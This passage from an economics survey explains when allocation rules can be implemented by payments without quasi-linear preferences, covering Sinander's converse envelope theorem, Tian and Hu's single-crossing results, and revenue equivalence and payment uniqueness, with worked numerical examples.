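Conversely, they proved that any such rule under which no component falls as the type rises is implementable if higher types are always willing to pay at least as much for a little more of each component. The theorem needs a boundary assumption, which the few earlier writers on the subject had overlooked. Without it, the payment may grow so fast that the equation has no solution. Suppose every type ranks outcomes by x − arctan p, so that the marginal willingness to pay is 1 + p². If type θ gets θ units and type 0 pays nothing, the solution is p = tan θ, which becomes infinite before θ reaches 1.6. No payments can implement a rule that also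 gives 2 units to type 2, because arctan p never reaches 1.6 and type 0 would therefore prefer two units at any price to nothing for free.

Guesnerie and Laffont exclude such cases by assuming that the marginal willingness to pay grows at most linearly with the payment. Tian and Hu's compensation assumption also excludes this example, because in it no price makes getting two units as bad as getting nothing.

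### Rules with jumps

Guesnerie and Laffont did not think that requiring piecewise smooth rules was a severe restriction, since the best mechanism usually turned out to satisfy it. But some outcomes, such as market reports containing different information, have no natural derivative. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, developed a first-order condition that needs none. Instead of asking whether one type gains from a small lie, he lets a whole interval of types misreport by the same small amount m and looks at their total utility:

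$$\frac{d}{dm}\int_r^t u_s\big(f(s+m),p(s+m)\big)\,ds\;\Big|_{m=0}=0\quad\text{for all } r \text{ and } t.$$

Suppose a seller gives an object to quasi-linear buyers with valuations of at least 60 and charges them 50. Every type except 60 can misreport slightly without changing the outcome, so the usual first-order condition holds for almost every type. But if all types overstate their valuation by m, those between 60 − m and 60 get the object and each gains about 10. Their total gain is about 10m, so its slope at m = 0 is 10 and Sinander's condition fails. At a price of 60, these types would lose at most m each, so the total loss would be at most m² and the slope would be zero.

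Sinander proves that a mechanism satisfies the envelope formula if and only if it satisfies this condition and truthful utility is absolutely continuous, which excludes jumps. To support a rule under which higher types never get less, he chooses payments that satisfy the envelope formula. His theorem then implies that agents do not gain from small lies, and a version of the single-crossing condition extends this to large ones. Choosing these payments is difficult without quasi-linearity, because they appear on both sides of the envelope formula. For this step, he assumes that utility varies smoothly with the type and continuously with outcomes and payments, and that the ordering of outcomes has no gaps.

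He uses the result to study the sale of information. For any set of reports in which higher types get more informative ones, a seller can find prices that lead each type to buy the report meant for it. If buyers can share their reports with each other, a seller can implement only these sets.

### Dropping smoothness altogether

Tian and Hu's theorem makes the differential equation unnecessary. They assume that types have an order, that outcomes have at least a partial order, and that payments can compensate for any change of outcome. Their single-crossing condition is ordinal. If a lower type weakly prefers a larger outcome at one payment to a smaller outcome at another, so does every higher type, and if the lower type's preference is strict, so is every higher type's. Under these assumptions, single crossing holds if and only if every rule that never gives a higher type a smaller outcome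 is strongly implementable.

The proof extends Rochet's method of removing types from a cycle. Suppose the highest type h comes between i and j, and let p_j be the payment of type j. Type h pays the p_h that makes it indifferent between f(h) at p_h and f(j) at p_j. If type i strictly preferred f(h) at p_h to f(j) at p_j, then by single crossing so would type h, since f(h) is at least as large as f(j), and this contradicts h's indifference. So i does at least as well by posing directly as j, and removing h never lowers what the cycle gives its first type. The lowest type can be removed in the same way. This leaves only cycles of two types, in which single crossing ensures that the first type does not gain.

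The painting example shows why single crossing is also necessary. Type 2 would pay more than type 1 for the painting if a costs less than 6, and less if a costs more than 6. So single crossing fails whichever type we rank higher, and the rule that gives type 2 the painting is not strongly implementable.

If the outcomes are fully ordered and single crossing holds strictly, a rule is implementable exactly when a higher type never gets a lower outcome. Nöldeke and Samuelson had proved this for types and outcomes in intervals, with continuous utility. Tian and Hu prove it without assuming intervals or continuity. They also show that if the types form an open interval, every non-decreasing rule, even one with jumps, is strongly implementable under Guesnerie and Laffont's conditions. Sinander's theorem on monotone rules also follows from their result.

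Tian and Hu prove that, in common settings with no lowest or highest type, payments can strongly implement all monotone rules only if the compensation assumption holds. When outcomes are only partially ordered, some rules that are not monotone may also be implementable, so a seller who considers only monotone rules could miss the best one.

### How far the allocation rule fixes the payments

With quasi-linear preferences, revenue equivalence means that any two payment rules for the same allocation rule differ by a constant. This definition does not work for the buyers with 100 in cash. If type 0 pays 20 instead of nothing, type 1's payment rises by only 14.1, from about 29.3 to 43.4. But type 0's payment still determines every other payment through the equation. Tian and Hu therefore define revenue equivalence to mean that any two payment rules that give one type the same utility give every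 type the same utility.

They characterise this property by extending the result of Heydenreich and colleagues. For each pair of types, they use the lowest utility that the second can have, given the utility of the first. A strongly implementable rule has revenue equivalence exactly when calculating this lowest utility from one type to the other, and then back again, always returns the original utility. In the earlier example, the two painting buyers have 10 and 16 in cash, and only the second gets the painting. If the first has a utility of 0, the lowest possible utility of the second is 0, when b costs 8. But if the second has a utility of 0, the first can have a utility as low as −6. The calculation starts at 0 and returns −6, so revenue equivalence fails. When a is free, b can cost anything from 5 to 8.

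On larger domains the allocation rule may determine the prices completely. Suppose there are quasi-linear buyers with every possible valuation and painting buyers with every possible amount of cash, and a seller offers a for free and b for 7. Let p_a and p_b be any prices that lead to the same allocation. Quasi-linear buyers buy the painting if they value it at 7 or more, so p_b must equal p_a + 7. Painting buyers buy it if they have at least 14 in cash, so a painting buyer with exactly 14 must be indifferent, which requires p_b = 7 + p_a/2. Both equations hold only if p_a is 0 and p_b is 7.

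This is the idea behind the uniqueness of payments in *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, where Kazumura and colleagues study a finite set of alternatives. Their posted-price property requires types that get the same alternative to pay the same amount. The richness conditions concern types that are indifferent among all alternatives at given prices:

- Under *one-point richness*, every price list that respects a given ranking of the alternatives makes some type indifferent among all of them.
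- Under *two-point richness*, this holds for certain pairs of price lists at once. If all prices are higher on the second list and the differences between prices are slightly smaller, some type is indifferent among all the alternatives on the first list and also on the second.

The domain of all quasi-linear preferences satisfies the first condition but not the second, because a quasi-linear buyer who is indifferent at two price lists must face the same price differences on both. The second condition holds if willingness to pay for better alternatives may fall, even by an arbitrarily small amount, as payments rise. Kazumura and colleagues show that adding suitable preferences close to quasi-linear ones is enough, even if the quasi-linear ones are then removed.

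Revenue equivalence in its usual form is therefore fragile. Once the domain includes every slight income effect of this kind, the payments are unique, so a rule with two or more alternatives is never strongly implementable. This result is consistent with Tian and Hu's theorem on monotone rules, because preferences on such domains are too varied to satisfy single crossing.

Because of this uniqueness, a seller looking for the best mechanism can still optimise over allocation rules alone, as with quasi-linear preferences. Kazumura and colleagues also prove, without a richness condition, that if buyers can walk away, a strategy-proof mechanism that maximises revenue charges nothing for the worst alternative.
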